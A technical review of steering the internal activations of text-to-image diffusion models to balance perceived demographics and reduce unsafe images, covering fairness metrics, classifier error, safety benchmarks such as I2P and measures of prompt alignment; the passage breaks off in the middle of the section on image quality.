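# Steering the internal activations of text-to-image diffusion models for fairness and safety, and what it costs in fidelity

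## How a text-to-image diffusion model works and where it can be steered

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and the newer FLUX.1 both work this way. Given the prompt "a photo of a programmer", the versions of Stable Diffusion draw a man nearly every time. Other prompts make these models produce nudity or violence.

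Steering methods change some of a network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on, while it generates an image. They leave the prompt and most or all of the trained weights unchanged. Researchers use steering to make perceived demographic groups appear in chosen proportions (debiasing) and to make nudity, violence and other unwanted content less likely (safety steering). Both uses can reduce fidelity, which covers how closely the picture follows the prompt (prompt alignment) and how good it looks (image quality). Researchers usually compare the results with those of the base model, the image generator as its maker released it.

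### From noise to a picture

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" is attribute-neutral, meaning that it doesn't specify the doctor's gender, age or skin colour. The model has to fill these in. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) divides the model into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder.

The text encoder, often CLIP or T5, is a pretrained language network that converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The latent, a small grid that represents the image in compressed form, starts as random noise. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. The denoising network removes noise from the latent over a series of denoising steps, and the autoencoder's decoder then expands the result into pixels.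 Smith and colleagues suspect that this compression loses some skin tones and facial features that were rare in the training data. If so, steering the denoising network could not restore them, because the decoder runs after it.

The network learns to denoise by practising on spoiled images. Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *RespoDiff*, give the standard account. A fixed schedule, typically of 1,000 steps, buries a training image in Gaussian noise a little at a time. The network receives the noisy latent z_t, the step number t and the caption y, and it has to predict the noise ε. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. Generation runs the schedule backwards:

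z_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (z_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(z_t, y, t)) + σ_t · n

Here ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, n is fresh random noise, and β_t, α_t, ᾱ_t and σ_t are constants from the schedule. Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little new noise. Faster sampling rules use the same trained network but skip most of the 1,000 steps, and 30 are often enough. Because each step starts from the previous step's output, a small change made early carries through to the finished picture.

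Most systems make the prompt pull harder than it would by itself, through a technique named classifier-free guidance. At every step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt (∅), and the sampler combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) + w · (ε_θ(z_t, y, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t))

The user sets the guidance scale w. At w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, but a common setting is 7.5. If the network predicts 0.2 at one position without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. The scale multiplies everything that the word "doctor" adds to the prediction, including the white coat and any tendency towards a male face.

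Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev predict a velocity, a closely related quantity, instead of noise. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that training draws a straight line from a noise sample to a real image, and the network learns to predict the direction of that line from any point along it. Generation follows the predicted direction in small steps. This changes little for steering, because generation is still a sequence of passes through one network, with activations that can be altered in each. FLUX.1-dev runs without the second, prompt-free pass by default. Stable Diffusion 3 keeps it, and *FAIRFLOW* applies steering to both passes in that model to keep guidance stable.

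### Inside the denoising network

Until recently the denoising network was nearly always a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the latent in stages, and its second half, the decoder, expands it again. Side connections carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder. The narrow middle is called the bottleneck, or h-space. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it has only 8 by 8 positions, with 1,280 numbers at each, so a single position covers a large patch of the picture. This makes the bottleneck an obvious place to try to change what is in the picture without changing its texture. Sreelatha and colleagues write the network as g(e(z, y), y), where the encoder e produces the bottleneck activations h and the decoder g turns them into the prediction.

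The U-Net also contains two kinds of attention layer. Both use one formula, which Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, give as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each row of Q (the queries) is a vector of length d that belongs to one image position. The layer compares it with every row of K (the keys), and the softmax converts the results into weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the rows of V (the values). In cross-attention, the keys and values come from the prompt's vectors, so a position where a face is forming can take much of its new content from the token "doctor". In self-attention, they come from the other image positions, which is how the two halves of a face come to match. The text encoder computes the prompt's vectors once, and every cross-attention layer uses the same set.

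Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev instead use a multimodal diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks with no narrow middle. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 24 blocks and FLUX.1-dev has 57. Each block updates both image and text tokens, using one joint attention computation rather than separate cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 keeps separate weights for the image and text streams throughout, whereas FLUX.1-dev merges the streams in its later blocks.

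As a result, the text features can pick up a stereotype during generation. Chen and colleagues tested this in Stable Diffusion 3 with three prompts run from the same seed (the number that fixes the starting noise): an occupation alone, the occupation with a stereotypical attribute, and the occupation with the opposite attribute. Early in generation, the text features of the plain prompt moved towards those of the stereotypical one. When the researchers steered only the image tokens, the text features shifted the other way, so image tokens do influence text features, and the drift need not come only from text tokens acting on one another. This architecture has neither a U-Net bottleneck nor U-Net cross-attention layers, so methods built for those parts cannot be applied to it, and anyone designing a new method must first find out which blocks matter.

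### The steering update

A steering vector is a direction in activation space which, when added, makes an attribute or concept more or less likely in the image. The simplest update is

h′ = h + αs

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, s is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Suppose a layer passed on just two numbers, h = (4, 3), and that s = (1, 2.5) pointed towards "woman". With α = 2 the layer would pass on (6, 8). With α = 0 nothing would change, and a negative α would push towards the opposite attribute. Every later layer computes with the altered numbers, and the weights stay as they were.

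In the example the activation also doubled in length, from 5 to 10. Later layers were trained on activations within a certain range of lengths, and a push that goes far outside that range degrades the picture. Chen and colleagues therefore shrink the result back to its original length while keeping its new direction, which would turn (6, 8) into (3, 4).

A crude way to obtain s is to record the activations for "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor" and subtract one from the other. Chen and colleagues found that these differences barely moved the gender balance in Stable Diffusion 3, and they trained their vectors instead. With either method, a single vector at a fixed strength pushes every image the same way. Generating half women and half men also requires choosing which direction to apply to each image and how often to use each direction.

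The same idea also works on the network's prediction. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fair Diffusion, which adds a term to the guidance formula. The term comes from short descriptions such as "female person" and "male person". For each image, the method randomly picks which description to promote and which to suppress, with probabilities that the user chooses. The term's weight plays the same role as α above.

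### The size of the two faults

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that covered 20 occupations in five gender-neutral phrasings. A face classifier labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The newest model was the least skewed, but the skew did not decrease steadily from one generation to the next.

| Model | Images classed as men | Nurses classed as men | Women's share minus US workforce share, average over occupations |
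|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 35% | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 41% | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 40% | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 42% | −20.4 points |

Most of the generated nurses were women, in line with the stereotype, but women made up at most 65% of them, compared with 87% of nurses in the United States. Across the ten occupations that women have traditionally held, the average shortfall ranged from 26 to 46 percentage points. The classifier agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 sample images. That is a small sample, but classifier errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Image size is a more serious concern for the comparison between model generations, because Gupta and Brown made every image at 512 by 512 pixels and the two newer models are designed for 1,024.

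The default is stronger for skin colour. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, used prompts for 151 occupations and found that a classifier labelled 87% of the faces from FLUX.1-dev as white, and 68% of those from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With German prompts, the share for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose to 97%. They also found that FLUX.1-dev produced nearly equal numbers of men and women on the plainest English prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues gave the same model a gender score of 0.084, on a scale where 0 means one group only and 1 means equal shares. Pooling across occupations probably explains much of the difference, since a model that draws only male mechanics and only female nurses looks balanced when the two are combined.

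Proprietary models also have demographic defaults. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 1,600 images from each of two models with prompts such as "a person" and "someone". A classifier labelled about 96% of the people from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 97% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as white. Gemini generated women 94% of the time, and GPT Image generated men 71% of the time. GPT Image's gender split depended heavily on wording, with 99% men for "a human being" and 72% women for "someone". A correction that always pushes towards women would therefore worsen the imbalance for some prompts.

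Training data explains part of the skew. In a 2023 study, Friedrich and colleagues compared the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.8 million training images of people at work. The model amplified the data's gender skew in 56% of occupations, matched it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. They also found related associations in CLIP, the text encoder. Because the data, the encoder and the output were all skewed, but not identically, no single component appears to be the only cause.

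The second fault, unsafe content, depends much more on what the user types. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested five open models on prompts for harmful scenes, with the external filters off. Human raters judged 89.2% of the images from gore prompts harmful, and 47.6% of those from sexual prompts. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on 10,000 prompts, 90% of them adversarial. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year, though some of that rise may only mean that newer models follow prompts more faithfully. On safe prompts, about 1% of the images from models trained for the same study were unsafe. Bias therefore appears in everyday use, but unsafe images come mostly from people trying to make them, so a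 safety method has to withstand deliberate attempts.

### Other places to intervene

Steering competes with four other remedies. Rewriting the prompt, such as by adding "female" or "Latino" before "doctor", works on any model, including one available only through a web service, but Smith and colleagues object that it leaves the learned association in place. Editing the text embeddings, such as by removing the gender component from the vector for "doctor", also requires no retraining of the denoising network, and it acts before the first denoising step. However, it cannot reach a skew that the denoising network adds. In tests by Chen and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, the embedding method FairImagen raised the average balance score of Stable Diffusion 3 only from 0.148 to 0.188. Fine-tuning, which trains the weights further, has the strongest evidence on safety. On a standard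 set of 4,703 provocative prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 15 after the fine-tuning that *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) describes. Anyone who copies the fine-tuned weights also gets the change. But every new target needs another round of training, and later training can undo earlier safety work. Friedrich and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on data without unsafe images, fine-tuned it on entirely safe pictures, and saw its unsafe rate rise by 8.7 points. Filters on prompts or finished images need no change to the model, as Wei and colleagues note, but Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *T2ISafety* that users can easily get around them. Filters are also of little use for debiasing, because no single picture of a male doctor is objectionable.

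Steering has the advantage of acting inside the denoising network, where some of the skew arises, and an operator can change its strength or turn it off for each request. It can also add very little running time when it only involves adding a stored vector. On Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues measured 0.056 extra seconds for adding their vectors, against 3.2 for FairImagen and 6.0 for Fair Diffusion. But Smith and colleagues warn that methods which compute a new correction at every denoising step slow generation considerably.

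Changing h requires running the network with access to its layers. Wei and colleagues call full access to a model's weights and code "white-box" and access to only the finished images "black-box". Google and OpenAI could steer their own models, but outsiders cannot, so most published results concern Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev. Open weights also limit the protection that steering provides. Chen and colleagues have in mind a company that runs the model as a service and applies the steering itself, but anyone who downloads the same model can leave the vector out.

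## Measuring demographic balance

Debiasing papers mostly measure success the same way. Researchers choose an attribute, such as gender, and a target share for each group. They write prompts that don't specify the attribute, generate a batch of images for each prompt, use a classifier to assign every pictured person to a group, and compute a score from the counts. Competing methods often differ by only a few hundredths on these scores, so small choices in the measurement procedure can determine which method looks best.

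### Prompts and labels

Many of the prompts come from WinoBias, a 2018 benchmark for gender bias in how software resolves pronouns. Image researchers reuse its list of 36 professions, which includes doctor, CEO, mechanic, nurse, secretary and housekeeper. Sreelatha and colleagues place each profession in five short templates, such as "photo of" and "headshot of". A harder version adds the word "successful".

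Adding the word "successful" to a prompt has large and erratic effects. On the deviation ratio, which runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for one group only, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.72 for cooks and 0.02 for successful cooks. For attendants, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.78. The average over all 36 professions hardly changes (0.68 and 0.70). A good average on one set of templates is therefore weak evidence of how balanced a single profession will be under a different wording.

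Most labelling uses one of three classifiers. FairFace and DeepFace are trained to predict attributes from faces. CLIP compares the whole image with a short text for each group, such as "a photo of a woman", and picks the closest match. A newer option is to question a model that accepts both images and text. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes asking such a model one question per group, such as whether the person appears Black, and scoring each group by comparing the strength of the model's "yes" and "no". The image is labelled with the highest-scoring group.

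### Three scores for the same counts

Let k be the number of groups, p_i the share of images in group i, and q_i the target share. The deviation ratio takes the group that is furthest from an equal share and divides its distance by the largest distance possible:

Δ = max_i |p_i − 1/k| / (1 − 1/k)

Fairness discrepancy, which Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, use, is the Euclidean distance between the measured shares and the target:

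FD = √( Σ_i (p_i − q_i)² )

Chen and colleagues use a fairness score that adds up the distances of all groups and reverses the scale, so that 1 means equal shares:

F = 1 − Σ_i |p_i − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

Suppose 25 of 30 images show men and 5 show women. The shares are 0.83 and 0.17, each 0.33 away from one half. The deviation ratio is 0.33/0.5 = 0.67, the fairness discrepancy is √(0.33² + 0.33²) = 0.47, and F is 1 − 0.67/1 = 0.33. The table gives three more cases, all with equal shares as the target.

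| Shares | Deviation ratio | Fairness discrepancy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83, 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

With two or three groups, F is always one minus the deviation ratio, but with four groups this relation may not hold. The last two rows have the same deviation ratio, although one generator leaves out two groups and the other includes every group. Fairness discrepancy differs between the two, but its maximum depends on the number of groups (0.71 for two, 0.87 for four), so its values for gender and race are not on the same scale.

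None of the scores shows which group is overrepresented, so opposite stereotypes cancel out only if researchers pool the images before scoring them. In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, the journal version of the Fair Diffusion paper, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) note that this cancelling made the base model look fair when they averaged women's share over their 150 occupations.

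### How much imbalance chance produces

A generator that tossed a perfectly fair coin for every image would still not score 0. Thirty tosses rarely give exactly 15 heads, and the deviation ratio counts a surplus of either kind as imbalance. For an even number n of images, the binomial distribution gives an expected deviation ratio of

C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2/(πn))

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n images. This is about 0.14 for 30 images and 0.065 for 150. Averaging over many professions does not lower it, since every profession contributes a positive amount.

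This matters for RespoDiff, the method of Sreelatha and colleagues, which scores 0.14 for gender. The paper gives the sample size both as 30 images per profession and as 5,400 images in total, which would be 150 for each of the 36 professions. A perfectly fair generator would average 0.14 with 30 images. But the paper's scores for single professions include 0.01 and 0.04, which are possible with 150 images but not with 30. Thirty images can only produce multiples of 0.067, or of 0.033 after averaging two runs. So 150 is almost certainly the right number, and RespoDiff's score is about twice what a perfectly fair generator would average with that many images. The excess comes largely from a few professions, including construction workers (0.81) and developers (0.53).

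SDisc, another method that works at the bottleneck, scores 0.17 in the same comparison. Sreelatha and colleagues copied its results from the original paper. Its gender scores are all multiples of 0.02, the spacing that 100 images would give. The floor for 100 images is 0.08, so part of RespoDiff's 0.03 lead may come from its larger sample.

| Study | Images per prompt or occupation | Labeller | Expected deviation ratio for a fair coin |
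|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 6 | DeepFace | 0.31 |
| Gupta and Brown | 100 per model | DeepFace | 0.08 |
| Sreelatha and colleagues | 30 or 150 | CLIP | 0.14 or 0.065 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 250 | FairFace | 0.05 |
| Zaleska and colleagues | 500 | FairFace | 0.04 |

The first row applies if Chen and colleagues score each of their 100 test occupations separately. In that case, a perfectly fair generator would average an F of only 0.69, so the 0.60 they report for gender on FLUX.1-dev is much closer to the best attainable score than it looks. Pooling all 600 images would remove most of this limit, but it would let opposite stereotypes in different occupations cancel out.

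A coin flip is the right comparison for methods that pick a group at random for each image, as RespoDiff does. A method that assigned exactly half the images to each group could score below the coin-flip floor.

Sampling error can also make a balanced model fail a fairness threshold. Friedrich and colleagues call an occupation fair if women's share is within 4 percentage points of one half. With 250 images, a model equally likely to generate a man or a woman would fall outside that range about 18% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 600 images. Gupta and Brown, who use 100 images for each occupation and model, allow for a sampling error of 9.8 points. Sixteen of their 80 combinations of occupation and model were too close to one half to be called skewed with confidence.

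### Which shares to aim for

The deviation ratio and F always use equal shares as the target, whereas fairness discrepancy works with any target. The choice of target can change whether a method appears to improve balance. If a method cut women's share of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 65% to 50%, it would score perfectly against equal shares but widen the gap with the US nursing workforce from 22 percentage points to 37.

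One argument for equal shares is that they don't carry existing inequalities into new pictures. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in the real world. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that showing women in male-dominated jobs could encourage young people to follow their interests. Equal shares also need no outside data, which makes them convenient for a benchmark.

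Equal shares are hardest to defend for age. Friedrich and colleagues also steered their 150 occupations towards equal thirds of people aged 0 to 19, 20 to 39, and 40 or over. If the steering succeeds, a third of the firefighters and doctors look younger than 20. Few people would call that fair, which shows that choosing equal shares for gender also depends on a judgement about gender that isn't part of the formula.

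Using workforce shares as the target avoids such results. Images of a job then reflect who does it, which suits users who want realistic scenes. Base models are far from this target too. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. However, this target applies the statistics of one country and year to users everywhere, along with whatever discrimination shaped them. Workforce statistics also provide no target for a prompt such as "a person stealing".

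Friedrich and colleagues would leave the choice to the user, who could ask for 70/30, the proportions in their own country, or a deliberate surplus of a group that has long been missing from advertisements. They decline to recommend one because they consider the question partly political. They also concede that someone could use the same control to strengthen a stereotype. A company that runs an image generator still has to pick a default for the many users who never change the setting.

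According to Smith and colleagues, most papers adopt a target demographic split without defending it, and few specify how close a generator must come to it. They add that a generator can reach 50/50 and still serve one group worse, for example by drawing its members less well. Published fairness scores usually measure the distance from equal shares, and whether a smaller distance is fairer depends on the attribute and the prompt.

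### Errors of demographic classifiers

All of these scores inherit the classifier's mistakes. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, worked out the effect for two groups. Let p be the true share of women, and let a_w and a_m be the probabilities that the classifier labels a woman and a man correctly. The measured share is on average

p̂ = p · a_w + (1 − p) · (1 − a_m)

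If both accuracies are 0.97, a true share of 0.10 appears as 0.124. Equal error rates pull the measured share towards one half, so a skewed generator looks slightly fairer than it is. In this example, the deviation ratio shrinks by 6%. Unequal error rates are more troublesome because they can make a balanced set of images look skewed. For such a set, the measured deviation ratio equals the difference between a_w and a_m. A classifier that recognised 99% of men and 92% of women would therefore give a deviation ratio of 0.07.

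To measure these errors, Teo and colleagues paid people to label about 9,000 images from each of two older face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. The lowest error they found for the face generators was 4.98%, meaning that a classifier with 97% accuracy misjudged one group's share by 4.98% of its true value. That error is larger than the fairness gains reported in three earlier papers, which were 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%. On Stable Diffusion, CLIP's error ranged from 1.49% to 9.14%, depending on the prompt.

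The formula can also be solved for the true share:

p = (p̂ − (1 − a_m)) / (a_w + a_m − 1)

This is the idea behind their correction, CLEAM, which reduced the 4.98% error to 0.62% and the 9.14% error to 0.05%. CLEAM requires knowing both accuracies on images like the ones being measured. Teo and colleagues estimated CLIP's accuracies on celebrity photographs, which worked well for close-up faces from an unsteered model. But steering can alter the images enough to change the error rates. Friedrich and colleagues found that FairFace performed poorly when their weaker guidance prompts produced people whose gender was less clear. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) compared widely used bias detectors with human labels and found the detectors inaccurate. It recommends excluding low-quality images before counting.

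Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces. For gender, CLIP was right 99.9% of the time, FairFace 99.7% and DeepFace 92.7%. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of 40,000 generated images, reports 99.2% for FairFace and 81.3% for DeepFace. Gupta and Brown's check of DeepFace was more favourable but used only 50 images.

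Chen and colleagues used DeepFace's labels to calculate their F scores. At 81% accuracy for both genders, even a generator that drew only men could not reach a deviation ratio above 0.63, yet DeepFace's labels put unsteered FLUX.1-dev at 0.92. Either DeepFace was more accurate on those images or its errors were mostly in one direction. One-sided errors would be worse for the study because they make a balanced generator look skewed.

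Friedrich and colleagues found that CLIP places images of men closer to science and engineering, and images of women closer to the arts and caregiving. When CLIP labels a picture of a doctor, the coat can affect the label as well as the face, which may bias it towards "man". CLIP's near-perfect accuracy on generated faces suggests that this effect on gender labels is small when the face is clear. Zaleska and colleagues limit the risk of circularity by using a CLIP-based classifier to find their steering vectors and FairFace to evaluate the results.

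Race is much harder to label. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured accuracies of 95.7% for FairFace, 95.3% for CLIP and 87.7% for DeepFace after dropping the Middle Eastern and Latino categories, which the classifiers often confused with others. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* reports that, with the Latino category included, CLIP labelled 212 of 500 white faces as Latino. Three evaluators agreed on only 14–26% of the images that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino.

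Human labels of race are also uncertain. *EquiSteer* (2026) had two people label 600 images without knowing which ones came from a steered model. On race, they disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with GPT-4o, the best automatic labeller tested. Classifier error could explain a difference of 0.03 between two methods on race, but it is far too small to explain a fall in the gender deviation ratio from 0.68 to 0.14, at least with CLIP or FairFace.

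### People the categories leave out

Researchers partly avoid these disagreements by using few categories. Sreelatha and colleagues count Black, Asian and white people. Zaleska and colleagues add an Indian category and merge East and Southeast Asian people into one group. But a generator that never drew a Latino or Middle Eastern person could score perfectly on either scheme, because the classifier must place everyone in one of the available groups.

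A gender classifier with two labels also cannot record a non-binary person, so drawing one neither raises nor lowers a method's score. Sreelatha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot represent a transgender identity unless it is trained for that concept, and that fixed categories may reinforce a narrow view of gender and race. Better labels would not be enough, since Friedrich and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion responded unreliably to the word "non-binary".

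*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) raises the more basic objection that appearance alone does not determine a person's gender, and that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people. A generated person has no identity beyond the picture, so a classifier can at most estimate how viewers would perceive that person. Several of the papers accordingly describe their labels as perceived or apparent attributes. Measuring perception is reasonable if the concern is what viewers learn from the pictures, but viewers may disagree with one another or with the classifier.

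Scoring attributes one at a time can hide a missing combination. If half the people in a set are women and half are Black, both scores are perfect even when every woman is Black and every man is white. In the eight models that *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* examined, young Black women would have made up 5.27% of the faces if age, gender and race had been independent. Four models produced none, and the other four averaged 1.3%.

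## Measuring unsafe content, prompt alignment and image quality

A model can generate equal numbers of male and female doctors but draw them badly or in scenes that no longer look medical. Debiasing papers therefore report prompt alignment and image quality alongside their demographic scores. Safety papers report these two measures along with the share of unsafe images. Software computes almost all of these scores, and its errors can make a steering method look better or worse than it is.

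### I2P and its two classifiers

Most safety papers use a set of test prompts called I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). They searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images for 26 keywords, such as "bullying" and "drug use", and kept the prompts used to generate the top 250 results for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven classes: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic language, so a filter for bad words would let nearly all of them through.

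Researchers usually check the images with two classifiers. The broader one, Q16, comes from Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. It compares CLIP's vector for an image with two learned vectors, one for acceptable pictures and one for inappropriate ones, and picks the closer match. The training photographs had moral ratings from 2,716 people on a five-point scale. Q16 classified about 96% of held-out photographs correctly, but this test excluded the 1,267 photographs with middling ratings, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

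Q16's creators designed it to flag too many images because they wanted a person to review the results. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it flagged 40,501 images, most commonly of gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but also 554 of ticks and 397 of spiders. It often misses explicit images because its training photographs contain almost no nudity. *Safe Latent Diffusion* therefore added NudeNet, which locates exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. An image counts as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or NudeNet finds exposed genitalia, and the reported rate is the share of images that are inappropriate. With ten images per prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a rate of 39%.

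At the strongest safety setting Schramowski and colleagues tested, this combination flagged 9% of images overall, and they estimate that it wrongly flags about that share. If it flags 9% of harmless images and catches every unsafe one, the same correction as for demographic classifiers turns a measured 39% into 33%, and a measured 16% into 8%. A method with a measured rate of 9% may therefore produce almost no unsafe images. Sampling error matters much less here than for demographic scores. With 4,703 prompts and a rate of 16%, the standard error is at most about half a percentage point, even if all images from the same prompt are always classified the same way.

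Researchers also apply the classifiers differently. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion transformers, counts an image as inappropriate if it shows any of nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach would count. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses the same confidence threshold as *SHIFT*, 0.6, but a different version of NudeNet's detector.

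Published rates for the unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore disagree. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports 48.9% using Q16 alone, which is higher than the 39% for Q16 and NudeNet together. Adding NudeNet cannot lower the rate on the same images, so a different version of Q16 or different image settings must account for some of the gap. Sreelatha and colleagues report 27%, which is almost certainly an error because their rates for the seven classes range from 34% to 51%, and no average of those can be 27%.

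### What the classifiers miss

NudeNet and Q16 detect harmful content but don't measure whether the image makes sense. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found that they often label meaningless noise as safe, so a steering method that ruins the image can get an excellent safety score. The paper instead uses a model that accepts both images and text to label each image as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, or irrelevant to the prompt. The last label identifies the ruined images.

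When developers use NudeNet both to steer a model and to measure success, the method may learn to avoid what NudeNet detects instead of avoiding nudity. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) calls this a circular dependency and adds two independent judges. One of them, GPT-4o, declined to score some unsafe images, and the researchers counted those refusals as unsafe. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model against NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, then tested it with Q16, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

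*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.943 between the violence scores of GPT-4o and Q16 across models and settings. This is better evidence that the two judges produce similar rankings than that they flag similar proportions of images, because two judges can correlate that closely even if one flags twice as many images as the other.

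### Newer safety benchmarks

Li and colleagues built T2ISafety from about 70,000 prompts in 12 tasks and 44 categories, covering toxicity, privacy and fairness. The test uses 2,669 prompts, 1,787 of them about toxicity. They also trained a classifier, ImageGuard, on human-labelled images. On three outside datasets, its F1 score (which combines the share of unsafe images found with the share of flags that are correct) was between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for GPT-4o. Testing on outside data matters because one older classifier scored 0.94 on its own dataset but 0.18 on another.

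Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, argue that many test prompts are too unclear to produce the intended content. They report that 32% of the images from I2P prompts were risky, compared with 51% for T2ISafety and 74% for their own 6,432 prompts. But they kept only prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which inflates the rates for those two models. They also generate two images per prompt and count the prompt as risky if either image is. If each image independently had a 50% chance of being risky, 75% of prompts would count as risky.

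The two benchmarks rank the base models in opposite order, so a safety claim based on one benchmark may not hold on another. On T2ISafety's toxicity prompts, 83% of SDXL's images were safe, compared with 57% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, SDXL produced risky images for 82% of prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 79%. The counting rule affects both models, so the prompts and the detectors more likely explain the reversal.

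*InGuard* (2026) introduces RevGen, a benchmark that grades the severity of sexual and gory prompts and includes harmless prompts written close to a risk category. The harmless prompts test whether a safety method also interferes with legitimate requests, which I2P cannot measure. *UniSAFE* (2026) extends safety testing to models that handle both text and images. I2P is still the most common benchmark for comparing methods, although its prompts date from 2022.

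### Prompt alignment

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the prompt:

CLIP score = (e_image · e_text) / (‖e_image‖ · ‖e_text‖)

Many papers multiply it by 100. Even a good match scores far below 100, so only differences from the base model are informative.

Debiasing papers need this score on two sets of prompts. Sreelatha and colleagues calculate it on the profession prompts that they steer, to test whether a doctor still looks like a doctor. They also calculate it on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to test for side effects on prompts unrelated to professions.

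A method can affect scores on profession prompts and COCO captions differently, so reporting only one can be misleading. FDF, a fine-tuning method, lowered the score from 27.51 to 23.90 on profession prompts, but only from 31.33 to 30.63 on COCO captions. BAct, which works at the bottleneck, scored slightly above the base model on profession prompts but 0.79 points below it on COCO.

For safety steering, the prompt-alignment score on the steered prompts is harder to interpret because it should fall when the method works, for example by adding clothes when a prompt asks for a naked person. COCO captions show whether steering degrades ordinary pictures, but few of those captions come close to unsafe content, so harmless prompts like those in RevGen are a stricter test.

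### Image quality

The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two whole sets of images:

1. The researcher generates a set of images and chooses a reference set, usually of real photographs.
2. Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, converts every picture into 2,048 numbers, called features.
3. For each set, the researcher calculates the mean of the features (μ) and their covariance matrix (Σ), which records how much they vary and which ones vary together.
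4. The following formula gives the distance between the generated set (g) and the reference set (r):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

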